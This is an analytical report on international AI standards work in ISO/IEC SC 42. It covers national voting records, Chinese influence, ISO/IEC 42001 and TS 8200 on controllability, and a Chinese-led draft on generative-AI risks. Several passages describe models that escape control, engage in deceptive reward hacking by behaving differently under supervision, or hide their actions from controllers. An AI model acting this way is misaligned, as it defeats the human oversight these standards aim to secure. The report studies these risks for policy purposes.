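| Proposed project | Editor from | Objected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for describing machine-learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States | Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, South Korea, Luxembourg, Sweden |
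| Removing personal identifiers from training data | India | United States | Brazil |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, United Kingdom | Australia, Brazil |
| Framework for human-machine teaming | Japan | None | Brazil |
| Quality of generative AI output data | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg, Switzerland |

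Proposals from China, India and South Korea all met objections, although the first row alone looks like a Western front against China. Two countries objected to the Chinese proposal and seven abstained, so more countries withheld support from it than from any other proposal at the meeting. The Indian proposal on generative AI data drew four objections, and eight countries in all withheld support from it. The other two Indian proposals also met objections. Only the Japanese project had none.

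The abstentions also look different in light of each country's voting record. Brazil abstained on all six proposals, Luxembourg on three, and Austria and Australia on two each. Only France, South Korea and Sweden abstained on the Chinese-edited project and on nothing else. If political distrust of China explains any of the abstentions, it most likely explains those three. South Korea's companies also compete directly with Chinese ones.

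Britain objected most often, six times across the meeting, including twice to longer timetables for projects with a German and a Canadian editor. The United States objected four times, three times to Indian projects and once to the Chinese one. At the Seoul plenary six months earlier, the United States made the only recorded objection, to a South Korean project on lightweight AI systems. The performance standard with a Chinese and an American co-editor passed unanimously at the same meeting. China and India did not object or abstain at either meeting.

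Over the two meetings, SC 42 considered ten proposals for new ballots, and six met objections. Those six included one of the two proposals with a Chinese editor, all three from India and both from South Korea. Ten cases are far too few for a statistical test, but they give no sign that objectors single out China.

The records contain no reasons for objections, and many of the reasons would have nothing to do with politics. At Seoul, SC 42 opposed a sister committee's software-testing project because it overlapped with one of SC 42's own. Countries may also object because a draft is immature, a subject seems unnecessary, or their experts are busy. They can also object early and fairly easily to a resolution to start a ballot. The decision on the project comes in the ballot that follows.

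The Chinese-edited project passed its ballot, and by December 2025 SESEC had listed it as ISO/IEC AWI 25623 ("AWI" stands for "approved work item"). China needed the votes of many other countries to pass the project, which Britain and the United States could not stop.

The topics missing from the proposals matter more for AI safety than who objected. None of the ten titles concerns biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, or how much capability is too much. At least in 2024, SC 42 had no frontier-risk norm for any country to vote against. This fits the explanation from immature science. It would also fit the racing game if governments saw no point in proposing limits that others would refuse. The records are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

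SC 42 has since moved closer to testing. Its 2024 business plan mentioned a possible project on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Singapore later proposed a project on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, which was on the agenda of SC 42's 17th plenary, held in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026. EnterpriseSG, the Singapore government's enterprise agency, expected more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States, Britain and China, and over 250 experts to attend (*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*). It presents the project as a national initiative, much as SAMR presents China's. A standard way of testing would reach the third rung of the ladder only if it also named a severe hazard to test for.

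### Who else is in the room

Organisations with category A liaison status can also propose standards. ISO listed 26 of them in June 2026, up from 17 in September 2024. They include the OECD, UNESCO, the World Trade Organization, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. MLCommons, an industry association that builds AI benchmarks, gained the status at Versailles. Three more organisations, including the European Parliament, take part only in working groups.

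SC 42's list of liaisons does not include any AI safety institute, the institutes' international network, or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. These organisations know the most about testing the strongest models. SC 42 may still include people with this expertise, because a national body can appoint staff from an institute or a developer as experts, and the list would not show their employer. But by June 2026 the institutes had not acquired the liaison status that would let them bring a proposal to SC 42 without a country to sponsor it.

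SC 42 also exchanges documents with dozens of other ISO and IEC committees, including those for nuclear instruments, dentistry and cinematography. ISO's biotechnology committee is not one of them, although help with biological weapons is among the first dangers that AI developers test for.

Eight of the 26 liaison organisations are European, including the European Commission, the telecommunications standards body ETSI and the industry group MedTech Europe. None of the 26 is Chinese. Europe can therefore influence the committee through many votes and these organisations, while China has one vote and the experts it appoints.

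### Capture or ordinary participation

Some observers think China is running a campaign to capture international standards bodies. Others see it as a large economy with many AI companies, doing what Germany, Japan and the United States have done for decades.

Those who fear capture can point to Chinese sources. The report by 付 describes a shift from "active participation" (积极参与) to taking the lead in international AI standards. In July 2025 the international group of China's SC 42 mirror committee planned to submit more proposals, turn Chinese standards into international ones and take leadership roles in governance, trustworthiness and data. The committee also planned to push for foreign adoption of its AI benchmarks. Chinese standards have become international ones before, as JTC 1's standards on low-code programming and on DevOps, a way of developing and running software, both began as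 Chinese standards.

The state also has a coordinating role. On 8 April 2026 the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which runs the mirror committee, brought together more than 30 senior figures and experts in Beijing. According to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), officials came from the industry and commerce ministries and the market regulator. Huawei reported on SC 42, a state research academy on the ITU, and Alibaba on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols.

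Yet the same meeting is good evidence for the ordinary reading. Participants discussed how Chinese AI companies struggle abroad because their products do not fit international standards and the companies adapt poorly to foreign rules. They concluded that standards had become critical for access to overseas markets. Exporters with that problem need to follow international standards as much as write them. Consistent with this, the first item in the international group's July 2025 plans was to adopt more international standards at home.

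Good organisation alone is not capture either. European interests also tended to prevail through organisation in Büthe and Mattli's study, and China's system of mirror committees and briefings looks like an attempt to copy that advantage. A coordinated delegation with better drafts may well get more of what it wants, and so may any other country that makes the same effort.

China would have captured SC 42 if it could get the committee to adopt texts that most other members oppose, or keep subjects they want off the agenda. The records from 2024 to 2026 show no case of either. China has about an eighth of the experts and one confirmed convenor, while other countries hold the chair and the secretariat and lead the groups on governance and trustworthiness. China does influence data and computing standards, and that influence is probably growing. It could favour Chinese companies in ways that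 a standard's title does not reveal, for instance if a text on training efficiency assumed methods that suit Chinese chips.

The evidence for capture on safety is thin. The one serious candidate is the China-led draft on generative AI. Its content, and what other countries did to it, will be better evidence than any count of posts. A change in who convenes WG 1 or WG 3 would also matter, because those groups write the norms that companies are most likely to apply.

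### American policy and export rules

The US government leans towards the first reading. In 2023 the Biden administration's standards strategy for critical and emerging technologies warned that strategic competitors were trying to tilt a neutral playing field to their own advantage. The section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies in the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) criticizes burdensome regulation and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directs the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

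The surveillance example comes from the ITU, where governments are the members. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing facial recognition standards there. In SC 42, by contrast, ANSI rather than the US government casts the American vote, after consulting companies and other interested parties. Federal agencies can send experts.

The policy is awkward for AI safety because it gives American delegates grounds to resist both Chinese-led texts and strict limits on capabilities. They could resist such limits even if Britain or Canada proposed them, because the plan treats burdensome rules as a problem whoever writes them.

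American export law could have prevented American and Chinese experts from working together on standards at all. Companies need a licence to send controlled American goods or technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and sharing technical information in a meeting can count as an export. The department added Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek to the list in 2019. Some American companies then held back in standards groups where Huawei was present, because they were unsure what their engineers could legally say.

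The department relaxed the rule in June 2020, letting companies share less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence if they did so to develop a standard. In September 2022 it extended the exemption to other listed organisations and to some software. American engineers can therefore work in the same SC 42 group as staff from Huawei, which reports to the Chinese government on that committee.

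The exemption covers only lightly controlled technology, which is enough for a vocabulary, a data format or a management standard. But a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon might depend on details that governments restrict much more tightly. In that case, American and Chinese experts could not lawfully draft the test together, even if both countries wanted it.

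## What the published standards require

SC 42's 2024 records contain no proposal about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. A standard with broad enough wording could still cover those risks. One way to check is to work out what each standard would require a developer to do about one severe risk.

Ten documents bear most directly on safety. SC 42 is responsible for eight, and SC 27, the security committee, is responsible for ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091. The last column gives the highest rung of the ladder that each document reaches.

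| Document | Subject | Type | Status | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI in an organisation | Requirements | Published 2023 | Process |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Managing AI risk | Guidance | Published 2023 | Process |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assessing an AI system's impact | Guidance | Published 2025 | Process |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | Definitions | Published 2022, amendment in draft | None |
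| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | Requirements and guidance | Published 2024 | Process, with general tests of control |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | Guidance | Working draft, October 2024 | Process |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety | Information | Published 2024 | Hazards and tests for machinery, none binding |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Functional safety | Requirements, guidance and examples | Working drafts, October 2024 | Probably tests, for machinery |
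| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security of AI systems | Guidance | Draft, 2025 | Hazards to the system itself |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | Privacy in AI systems | Guidance | Draft, 2025 | Hazards to personal data |

None of the published documents sets a norm for frontier AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 deserves the closest reading because it is the one companies get certified against.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and a dangerous model

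The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, Annex A lists controls (measures against risk), and Annex B gives guidance on each control. The clause headings and much of the wording are common to all ISO management system standards, including those for quality and information security. Most of the AI-specific content is in clause 6 and the annexes. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, including a clinic with a scheduling chatbot and a company that trains the world's strongest model.

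Suppose a developer runs an experiment using harmless tasks that stand in for making a dangerous pathogen. Untrained people complete 12% of the tasks without the developer's new model and 30% with it. The developer wants to release the model and conform to ISO/IEC 42001. The table shows what an auditor could demand.

| Clause | What the developer must do | What an auditor could demand here |
|---|---|---|
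| 4. Context | Identify relevant issues and interested parties, and set the scope of the management system | A written scope, and evidence that the developer considered the law and the people affected |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The policy, and who answers for it |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess risks and impacts, and plan how to treat them | The criteria, assessments that include the pathogen finding, a treatment plan and a manager's approval |
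| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Evidence that the people who judged the finding were competent to do so |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and check that the treatments work | Test results for the safeguards |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor, audit internally and hold management reviews | Audit results and the decisions that top management took |
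| 10. Improvement | Correct breaches and remove their causes | A record of any breach and of the response |

The developer first chooses the scope of its management system. Clause 4 requires it to consider its purpose, its legal position and the needs of interested parties, but the developer sets the boundary. It could include only a customer service product that runs on an older model, which would leave the new model outside the audit. An auditor could question that boundary, but no clause specifies where it must be.

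If the model is within the scope, Clause 6.1.4 requires the developer to assess its effects on individuals and societies, under foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A developer can hardly call a form of misuse unforeseeable after measuring it, so it must document the result and take it into account in its risk assessment. An assessment that omitted the experiment would be a nonconformity, the standard's term for a failure to meet a requirement.

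The standard requires the developer to repeat its assessments at intervals it plans itself, or when significant changes are proposed. A release would count as a significant change on any ordinary reading. But the standard does not define the term, so the developer could arguably leave a discovery about a model already on the market until the next planned assessment.

The developer then compares the risk with its own criteria. Clause 6.1.1 requires criteria that help separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones but does not supply any, so two developers can respond differently to the same result and both conform to ISO/IEC 42001. In the experiment, the model multiplied people's success by 2.5. If Developer A's criteria rule out any model that doubles success, it must treat the risk, for example by filtering questions about biology, and then check whether the filter works. Developer B,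 whose criteria allow up to five times the success, can accept the risk and release the model as it is.

Developer A could also raise its limit to three after seeing the result. The standard requires control over changes to documents, so an auditor could ask to see both versions and ask who approved the new one. An auditor might also object that the assessments were no longer comparable, since clause 6.1.2 requires a process that can give consistent results. But no clause prohibits changing a limit after it has been set.

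Someone in management must approve the risk treatment plan and accept any remaining risk. This makes it harder for a company to release a dangerous model through inattention, and it leaves a record that a court or regulator could use. However, the person who accepts the risk works for the developer, and the standard does not require an outsider to agree.

Under the standard, public expectations bind a developer only if it has accepted them. The standard defines interested parties broadly enough to include the public, and its definition of a requirement includes expectations that are "generally implied". The public surely expects companies not to help people spread disease, but clause 4.2 lets the developer determine which of these requirements its management system will address. The AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and a legal ban on releasing a model that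 helps people spread disease would be one, though the duty to stop would then come from the law.

Without such a law, a duty to stop can come only from rules the developer chooses to adopt. Internal audits under clause 9 check the management system against the developer's own requirements as well as the standard's. If Developer A released the model in breach of its criteria, clause 10 would treat this as a nonconformity and require it to bring the problem under control, deal with the consequences and consider how to remove the cause. The natural correction would be to withdraw the model. Developer B would have nothing to correct, because it would have broken no rule of its own.

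#### The controls in Annex A

Annex A contains 38 controls in nine areas, from policies and data to suppliers. The developer works out which controls it needs, compares them with the annex to check for gaps, and adds its own if necessary. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies including or excluding each one. An auditor can use the statement as a checklist and ask, for example, why the developer left out the control on monitoring.

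Several controls would matter in the pathogen case. A developer that applied them would:

- assess and document the effects on individuals and societies throughout the system's life (A.5.4 and A.5.5)
- set criteria for verifying and validating the system (A.6.2.4)
- ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment (A.6.2.5)
- keep event logs, at least while the system is in use (A.6.2.8)
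- give staff a way to report concerns (A.3.3), which the guidance says should protect them from reprisals

The control on deployment is the closest the standard comes to a response rule. Annex B advises organisations to have release criteria, such as tests to pass or approvals to obtain, but it suggests no values for them, and organisations do not have to justify departing from its guidance. The control on incidents (A.8.4) requires a plan for informing users. Whether the developer must also inform a government depends on the law where it operates.

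Annex B names some hazards, including election deepfakes, unfair refusal of loans and deaths from malfunctioning vehicles. It also advises organisations to analyse how people could misuse their systems, but it does not mention biological weapons. Annex C lists seven sources of risk, including opaque models, faulty hardware and poor training data. Most of the seven concern systems that work badly or that nobody understands, rather than systems like the pathogen model, which is dangerous because it works well.

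This approach suits a standard for organisations of every size, most of which will never own a model that could help someone develop a pathogen. The AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, also lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A NIST table comparing the framework with a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001 pairs clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3 with the framework's item on setting the level of risk management according to the organisation's "risk tolerance".

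The wording of a standard doesn't show how developers behave. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 might file its assessments and ignore them, and an uncertified one might hold back a model that the standard would let it release. Outsiders may find it hard to tell what a developer actually does, because the standard requires it to share its policy and list of controls with interested parties only "as appropriate".

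### Risk, impact and vocabulary

ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for advice on managing risk. ISO/IEC 23894 takes its principles and its process from ISO 31000, a general standard that a bank or a building firm could use, and adds advice for AI. The process runs as follows:

1. Set the scope and context of the exercise, and the criteria for judging risk.
2. Identify the risks.
3. Analyse their consequences and likelihood.
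4. Evaluate them by comparing the results with the criteria.
5. Treat those that need it.

Throughout the process, the organisation consults the people concerned, monitors the results and keeps records. ISO/IEC 23894 adds lists of objectives and risk sources for AI, and relates the process to the stages of an AI system's life. The options for treating a risk in ISO 31000 range from abandoning the activity to retaining the risk by informed decision. A developer with the pathogen model could therefore follow the guidance whether it shelved the model or released it. European bodies have also adopted ISO/IEC 23894, and BSI (2024) renumbered the British edition as a European standard in February 2024.

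The AI standards' reliance on ISO 31000 also affects what counts as a risk. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a Technical Report for engineers, gives this definition alongside the one safety engineers use, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. For an engineer, the pathogen model is a risk because people could die. Under the broader definition, a late launch is also a risk if the developer's objective is to lead the market, and managers may weigh the two against each other. ISO/IEC 42001 shortens the definition to "effect of uncertainty" and lets organisations use the engineering definition if it suits their sector.

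ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on the impact assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. It covers when to carry them out, who should be responsible, what to record about the system and its data, and how to describe benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse. It also advises organisations to set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. An organisation that followed this advice would have written limits, but it would again have set them itself.

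ISO/IEC 22989 defines the terms the other standards rely on, and ISO/IEC 42001 makes it a binding reference. The 2022 edition predates the spread of chatbots, so SC 42 drafted an amendment on generative AI. Countries voted on it between August and November 2025, and European publication is planned for March 2027. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. The definition sets no minimum size or capability, so it does not distinguish the models that could help someone work on a pathogen.

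The draft amendment also describes AI alignment as the effort to keep an AI system's use and outcomes in line with human values, expectations and objectives. Safety alignment is the part of this effort that puts safeguards into the system and its use. Researchers often use "alignment" more narrowly, for whether a model itself pursues the goals its developers intended. The draft doesn't specify whose values count, so Beijing, Brussels and Washington could all accept it and still train models to give quite different answers.

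### Control over AI systems: ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO/IEC TS 8200, which had a Chinese editor, is about whether someone can step in and change what an AI system is doing. Work began in August 2021, and ISO/IEC published the Technical Specification in April 2024.

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) uses a definition of control from software engineering, in which controlling a system means monitoring its output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any difference. The controller is an authorised human or another agent outside the system, so it can be a machine. The specification treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the work and one that makes control possible, and counts the second as an outside agent. A monitoring program that a developer built into its own product could therefore be the controller.

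A system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

- It can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act.
- It can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, which then change its state.

The controller acts through control points, which are parts of the system's interface such as a switch or a software function. The span of control is the set of control points that serves a particular purpose.

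#### Handing over control

In a transfer of control, one controller takes over the control points ("engagement") and another releases them ("disengagement"). A self-driving car might need such a transfer if its sensors fail in heavy rain.

1. The car shows the driver its speed, its position and the fact that its sensors are failing.
2. The driver takes the wheel and the pedals, and the car confirms the handover.
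3. The automatic system lets go of the steering and brakes.
4. The driver brakes.
5. The car slows down and stops.

The transfer is complete at step 3, before anyone has changed what the car does. Control is step 4, and the change of state is step 5. Transfer and control are separate because either can fail without the other. For example, a driver may take over smoothly and then brake too late. Transfers also take time, energy and other resources. The driver may not be paying attention, and the car may lack reliable evidence that the driver has taken over.

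If an attempt to change a system's state fails, the operator may be able to return it to its earlier state and try again. According to the specification, some side effects are irreversible, especially in manufacturing. Stopping an AI agent likewise doesn't undo an email it has already sent or a money transfer it has already made.

#### Safe states and what to verify

A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any uncertain one. Whether a state is safe is separate from whether the system works as specified. In the specification's example, an AI system that wrongly blocks a loan has failed but is not in an unsafe state. The pathogen model answers the question as designed, but the result is unsafe.

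Designers should define states that are meaningful for the system's purpose, last long enough to test, can be observed and can be reached by defined operations. They should choose the target states that a controller may need, such as "stopped", and then verify and validate the changes that lead to them. The specification covers functional and non-functional testing. For the car, a functional test would check whether the driver can take over, and a non-functional test might measure how long it takes. Validation can be retrospective. Two annexes give examples of how to document the results.

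This advice is easier to apply to a car than to a large language model. The specification acknowledges that designers cannot determine all of a deep learning model's outputs in advance, so the model may always have states that nobody has identified. If such a state counts as uncertain, it is unsafe by definition, and no developer could show that its model is always in a safe state.

The definition of loss of control has a similar difficulty. A system is out of control if it cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because of broken communications, defects, lack of resources or security problems. This fits a robot that has lost its signal better than it fits a capable model that receives an instruction to stop, could obey, and instead hides what it is doing. Such a model would fail the condition that a system must show its state, but a controller who relied on the model's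 own reports might not notice.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that engineering definitions of control are too narrow for systems that nobody engineered, such as social systems. It also argues that control exists at different levels and can be lost at a lower level without being lost at a higher one. For example, a driver may lose control of one car while the government can still take every car of that model off the road. ISO/IEC TS 8200 deals with the lower level, control of the individual system.

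The specification would help the developer of the pathogen model build a reliable way to switch it off, but it would not settle when to do so. If the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone could run a copy that the switch would not affect.

#### From the proposal to a shared text

The published introduction to ISO/IEC TS 8200 is worded more mildly than the proposal. In the proposal, a transfer of control "should be easily executable" within reasonable limits, and its effectiveness "needs to be tested". In the introduction, the transfer "ideally" occurs within such limits, and its effectiveness "can be tested". This may not mean that countries weakened the text, because ISO and IEC keep requirements out of introductions, and the specification has a separate clause for requirements on controllability.

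The resulting standard contains little that is distinctively Chinese. Just over half of its definitions come from earlier standards. Its central definitions, such as those of a controller and a safe state, are its own, but they use neutral engineering terms. Its examples include air conditioners, televisions and loans. It does not specify who authorises the controller, so a company, a regulator or a ministry could do so. That makes the standard easy for different political systems to share. SIS (2024), the Swedish standards body, has published an identical version, and CSA, a Canadian standards organisation, has adopted it too. GSO (2025), which writes standards for the Gulf states, approved its own edition in October 2025.

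SC 42 is also building on ISO/IEC TS 8200 with ISO/IEC 42105, which has a Japanese editor and gives guidance on human oversight. Its scope states that it extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, according to the BIS list from October 2024. Controllability is a technical precondition for human oversight, since people cannot oversee a machine that has no means of accepting instructions. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers those means, whoever the controller is, while ISO/IEC 42105 covers the people who use them to monitor and control AI systems. This guidance could fill a gap in ISO/IEC 42001, which recommends human reviewers with the authority to override an AI system but gives little detail on how to organise their work.

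In October 2024, ISO/IEC 42105 was a working draft in WG 3, the trustworthiness group, where a Japanese editor was extending a Chinese editor's text under an Irish convenor. This is good evidence that experts from different political systems can build on each other's work. Their agreement is also the undemanding kind that theory predicts.

### Functional safety, security and privacy

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in machinery, vehicles and industrial plant. AI can be part of a safety function, such as a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near. It can also control equipment that conventional safety devices guard, and engineers can use it to design safety functions. The report explains that machine learning is hard to verify because there may be no complete specification to test against, tests cannot cover every case, and a system that keeps learning changes after it has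 passed its tests. It suggests remedies such as redundant components and a supervisor that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. As a Technical Report, it is not binding.

TR 5469 builds on IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which sorts safety functions into four integrity levels with numerical limits on failure. For a function in continuous use, the highest level allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per hundred million hours. Standards bodies can therefore agree on strict safety thresholds when engineers know how to estimate the probability of failure, although the operator must still analyse the hazard to decide which level a function needs. Nobody can yet estimate with similar confidence the probability that a model will help someone cause an epidemic. Functional safety also does not cover a chatbot that gives accurate but dangerous advice,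 because nothing has malfunctioned.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 will turn some of this into requirements. A joint group of SC 42 and IEC's functional safety subcommittee, SC 65A, is writing it in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and worked examples. According to its proposal, the guidance is meant to help developers of safety-related systems. The proposal mentions unpredictable behaviour in complex situations and the difficulty of validating AI decisions. All three parts were working drafts in October 2024. They could well include binding tests for the safety of machines, but not for the misuse of general-purpose models.

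ISO/IEC 27090, from SC 27, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems and was still a draft in 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 already lists three such threats: data poisoning (corrupting the training data), model stealing, and model inversion (extracting training data from a model). It advises organisations to identify them but does not prescribe defences. Security would matter a great deal in the pathogen case, because a thief who copied the model could remove its safeguards. ISO/IEC 27090 could show developers how to reduce that danger, but as guidance it could not require a particular level of protection.

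SC 27's companion draft, ISO/IEC 27091, was at a similar stage in 2025. It covers privacy risks, such as a model revealing personal data it was trained on, but has almost no bearing on the most severe risks.

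## A Chinese-led draft on the risks of generative AI

ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention biological weapons, but another SC 42 project, ISO/IEC TS 25568, did raise the danger of biological knowledge, at least in 2024. This planned Technical Specification will give guidance on the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. China's national body proposed it, and an Alibaba employee leads the work.

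The project's proposal form and outline cover chemical and biological dangers, cyberattacks and models that escape control, although its title doesn't suggest severe risks. The project is therefore a good test of whether such content can enter SC 42's work and who can introduce it.

### What China proposed

The proposal form, dated 8 April 2024, lists SAC as the proposer and Qing An of Alibaba as the project leader (ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024)). SAC wanted WG 3, the trustworthiness group, to finish a Technical Specification in 24 months. It justified the project by pointing to three gaps:

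- ISO/IEC 23894 describes how to manage AI risk but has no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI. It also lacks detail on the consequences to expect and the factors that make them likely.
- ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for designing and operating AI systems but none for the particular risks of generative AI.
- No ISO standard identifies who should deal with those risks.

The second point is fair, although ISO/IEC 42001 is general on purpose. SAC's remedy was more detailed guidance, which would still leave the decisions to the organisation.

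The form lists nine risks that generative AI creates or worsens. The first is that easy access to knowledge might help malicious people cause harm without specialised training. SAC gave malware and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) knowledge as examples. The other eight are false output, errors that mislead other software, unethical content, over-reliance that opens people to manipulation, leaks of sensitive information, copyright infringement, user feedback that corrupts a model's behaviour, and attacks through prompts.

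SAC paired five of the nine risks with a benefit. For instance, the access to knowledge that might help an attacker also makes research more productive. SAC also expected the standard to bring large companies public trust and market acceptance, and to let small ones sell evaluation and audit services.

The proposer changed before countries voted. The ballot version, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), lists SC 42 itself as the proposer and gives a contact at ANSI, the committee's secretariat. An is still the project leader, and the list of risks is the same, including CBRN knowledge. Between the two proposals, a planning group within WG 3 worked on the outline, and its outline of 26 June 2024 replaced an earlier one. WG 3 has experts from many countries, so outsiders cannot tell who wrote which line.

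Some of the outline's wording appears to be American. The phrases "dangerous or violent recommendations" and "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" are also names of risk categories in NIST's April 2024 draft profile on generative AI. The outline is therefore weak evidence of specifically Chinese concerns, but better evidence that Chinese experts were willing to work from a list of dangers that Americans would recognise.

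### Eight objectives

ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of objectives, so an organisation that follows it first lists its objectives and then looks for whatever could affect them. ISO's outline, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, follows this method. Its eight objectives are in effect a list of hazards, and for each one it notes how generative AI differs from conventional AI.

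| Objective | Compared with conventional AI | Hazards listed |
|---|---|---|
| Human autonomy | Refined | Wrongly specified goals; models that escape control or act differently when supervised |
| No catastrophic threat | New | Easier access to CBRN information; hacking, malware and phishing; false information at scale; abusive content; manipulation |
| No large-scale incitement or deception | Bigger impact | Exploiting people's trust; addiction; self-harm; dangerous advice |
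| Accuracy | New | False or invented content |
| Privacy and copyright | Refined | Personal data or protected works in training data or output |
| Transparency and accountability | Bigger impact | People who do not know they are dealing with AI; unclear responsibility |
| Fairness | Bigger impact | Biased or uniform output; unequal benefits |
| Security and resilience | Refined | Malicious prompts; corrupted training data |

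The full title of the second objective is "No catastrophic threat to human, society and environment by generated knowledge", but some of the risks it covers are less severe. The outline lists CBRN information and cyberattacks alongside obscene content and emotional attachment to chatbots, without ranking them. A company could spend most of its effort on offensive content and still treat the objective as covered.

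The drafting would also make the objective hard to apply. The line "Generated knowledge shall fully consider its influence on societal safety and stability" gives no person or company a duty, because knowledge cannot consider anything. "Shall" is also out of place, because ISO and IEC reserve it for requirements and use "should" for recommendations, and the document's scope covers only guidance. With both faults corrected, the line would be advice to developers.

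The objective on human autonomy covers two ways a model could escape control. In deceptive reward hacking, a model learns to act differently when people are supervising it, because this leads to higher rewards in training. In auto-induced distributional shift, a model changes the inputs it will later receive. A recommendation system might do this by steering its users towards tastes that are easier to predict.

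The outline thus directly covers models that hide what they are doing, the case that ISO/IEC TS 8200's definition of loss of control handles poorly. Yet SAC's review of sixteen related ISO documents omits TS 8200, although that document had a Chinese editor and came out in the same month as the form.

For security, privacy, bias and ethics, SAC planned to draw on other ISO documents, including the security guidance in ISO/IEC 27090. Judging by SAC's descriptions, none of the sixteen documents in the review deals with weapons, so the experts would have to write any guidance on CBRN knowledge largely from scratch or find it outside ISO.

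The outline's accuracy objective also calls for content that matches "mainstream social values", while its fairness objective calls for content that matches society's various preferences. The outline does not specify whose values count as mainstream.

### Where the risks come from, and who deals with them

The outline lists 21 sources of risk across eight stages of an AI system's life, from inception to retirement. It classifies only two as new, the generated content itself and reinforcement learning with human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the model for answers like those they preferred. The model could learn to manipulate the reward and behave well only under supervision.

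The outline describes nine of the 21 risk sources only as the same as in conventional AI. These nine cover testing, deployment, re-evaluation and retirement. This is a serious weakness for severe risks. A developer would normally discover during testing that its model can help someone make a pathogen, but ordinary tests check whether a system does its job and could easily miss this. The outline also treats poor protection of the model as a conventional problem, although the theft of a model that can help with weapons could do far more harm than the theft of a spam filter.

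SAC's third complaint was that no standard assigns responsibility. The outline addresses this with a second table, which matches the sources of risk to the parties involved. These are its main entries.

| Stage | Sources of risk | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Training data, algorithms, data annotation, human feedback | Data provider, foundation model developer, developer of the fine-tuned model |
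| Verification and validation | Testing data and methods | AI developer, evaluator, auditor |
| Deployment | Insecure environment, unprotected or vulnerable model | AI provider, developer, system integrator |
| Operation, inputs | Data from users and third parties | AI provider, data provider, customer |
| Operation, outputs | Generated content, malicious use, lack of transparency | AI provider, regulators |

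Responsibility for malicious use thus falls to regulators and the provider, the company that offers the system to users. The company that trained the underlying model does not appear in that row. The reasons given in the outline are that malicious users are hard to manage at the level of the model, and that holding any single party accountable for what they do would be unreasonable.

The argument has some force, because a developer that has published its model's weights cannot see who is using the model or cut anyone off. But it can test the model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, and no provider can recall the weights afterwards. Before release, the developer has the most control over the worst misuse.

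The outline does leave developers some of the work. Under data annotation, it describes training a model to recognise harmful requests. The division between developers and providers matters less when one company both trains a model and sells access to it, as the leading American developers do. It matters most for open models. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models, so the division would suit it, as it would suit American companies that do the same. The records do not show whether commercial interest influenced the table.

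The table is also ambiguous, because its clause is about parties "responsible for risk addressing" but its title refers to parties "facing the risks". A hospital that uses a chatbot faces the risk of a data leak but isn't necessarily responsible for preventing it. Regulators are an odd entry under either reading, since a voluntary standard for organisations cannot assign duties to a government.

### How far up the ladder it goes

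On the ladder, the outline stops at the second rung.

| Rung | What the 2024 outline contains |
|---|---|
| Process | The risk management process from ISO/IEC 23894, and the parties involved at each stage |
| Hazard | CBRN information, hacking and malware, uncontrollable autonomy, different behaviour under supervision |
| Test | None |
| Threshold | None |
| Response | None |

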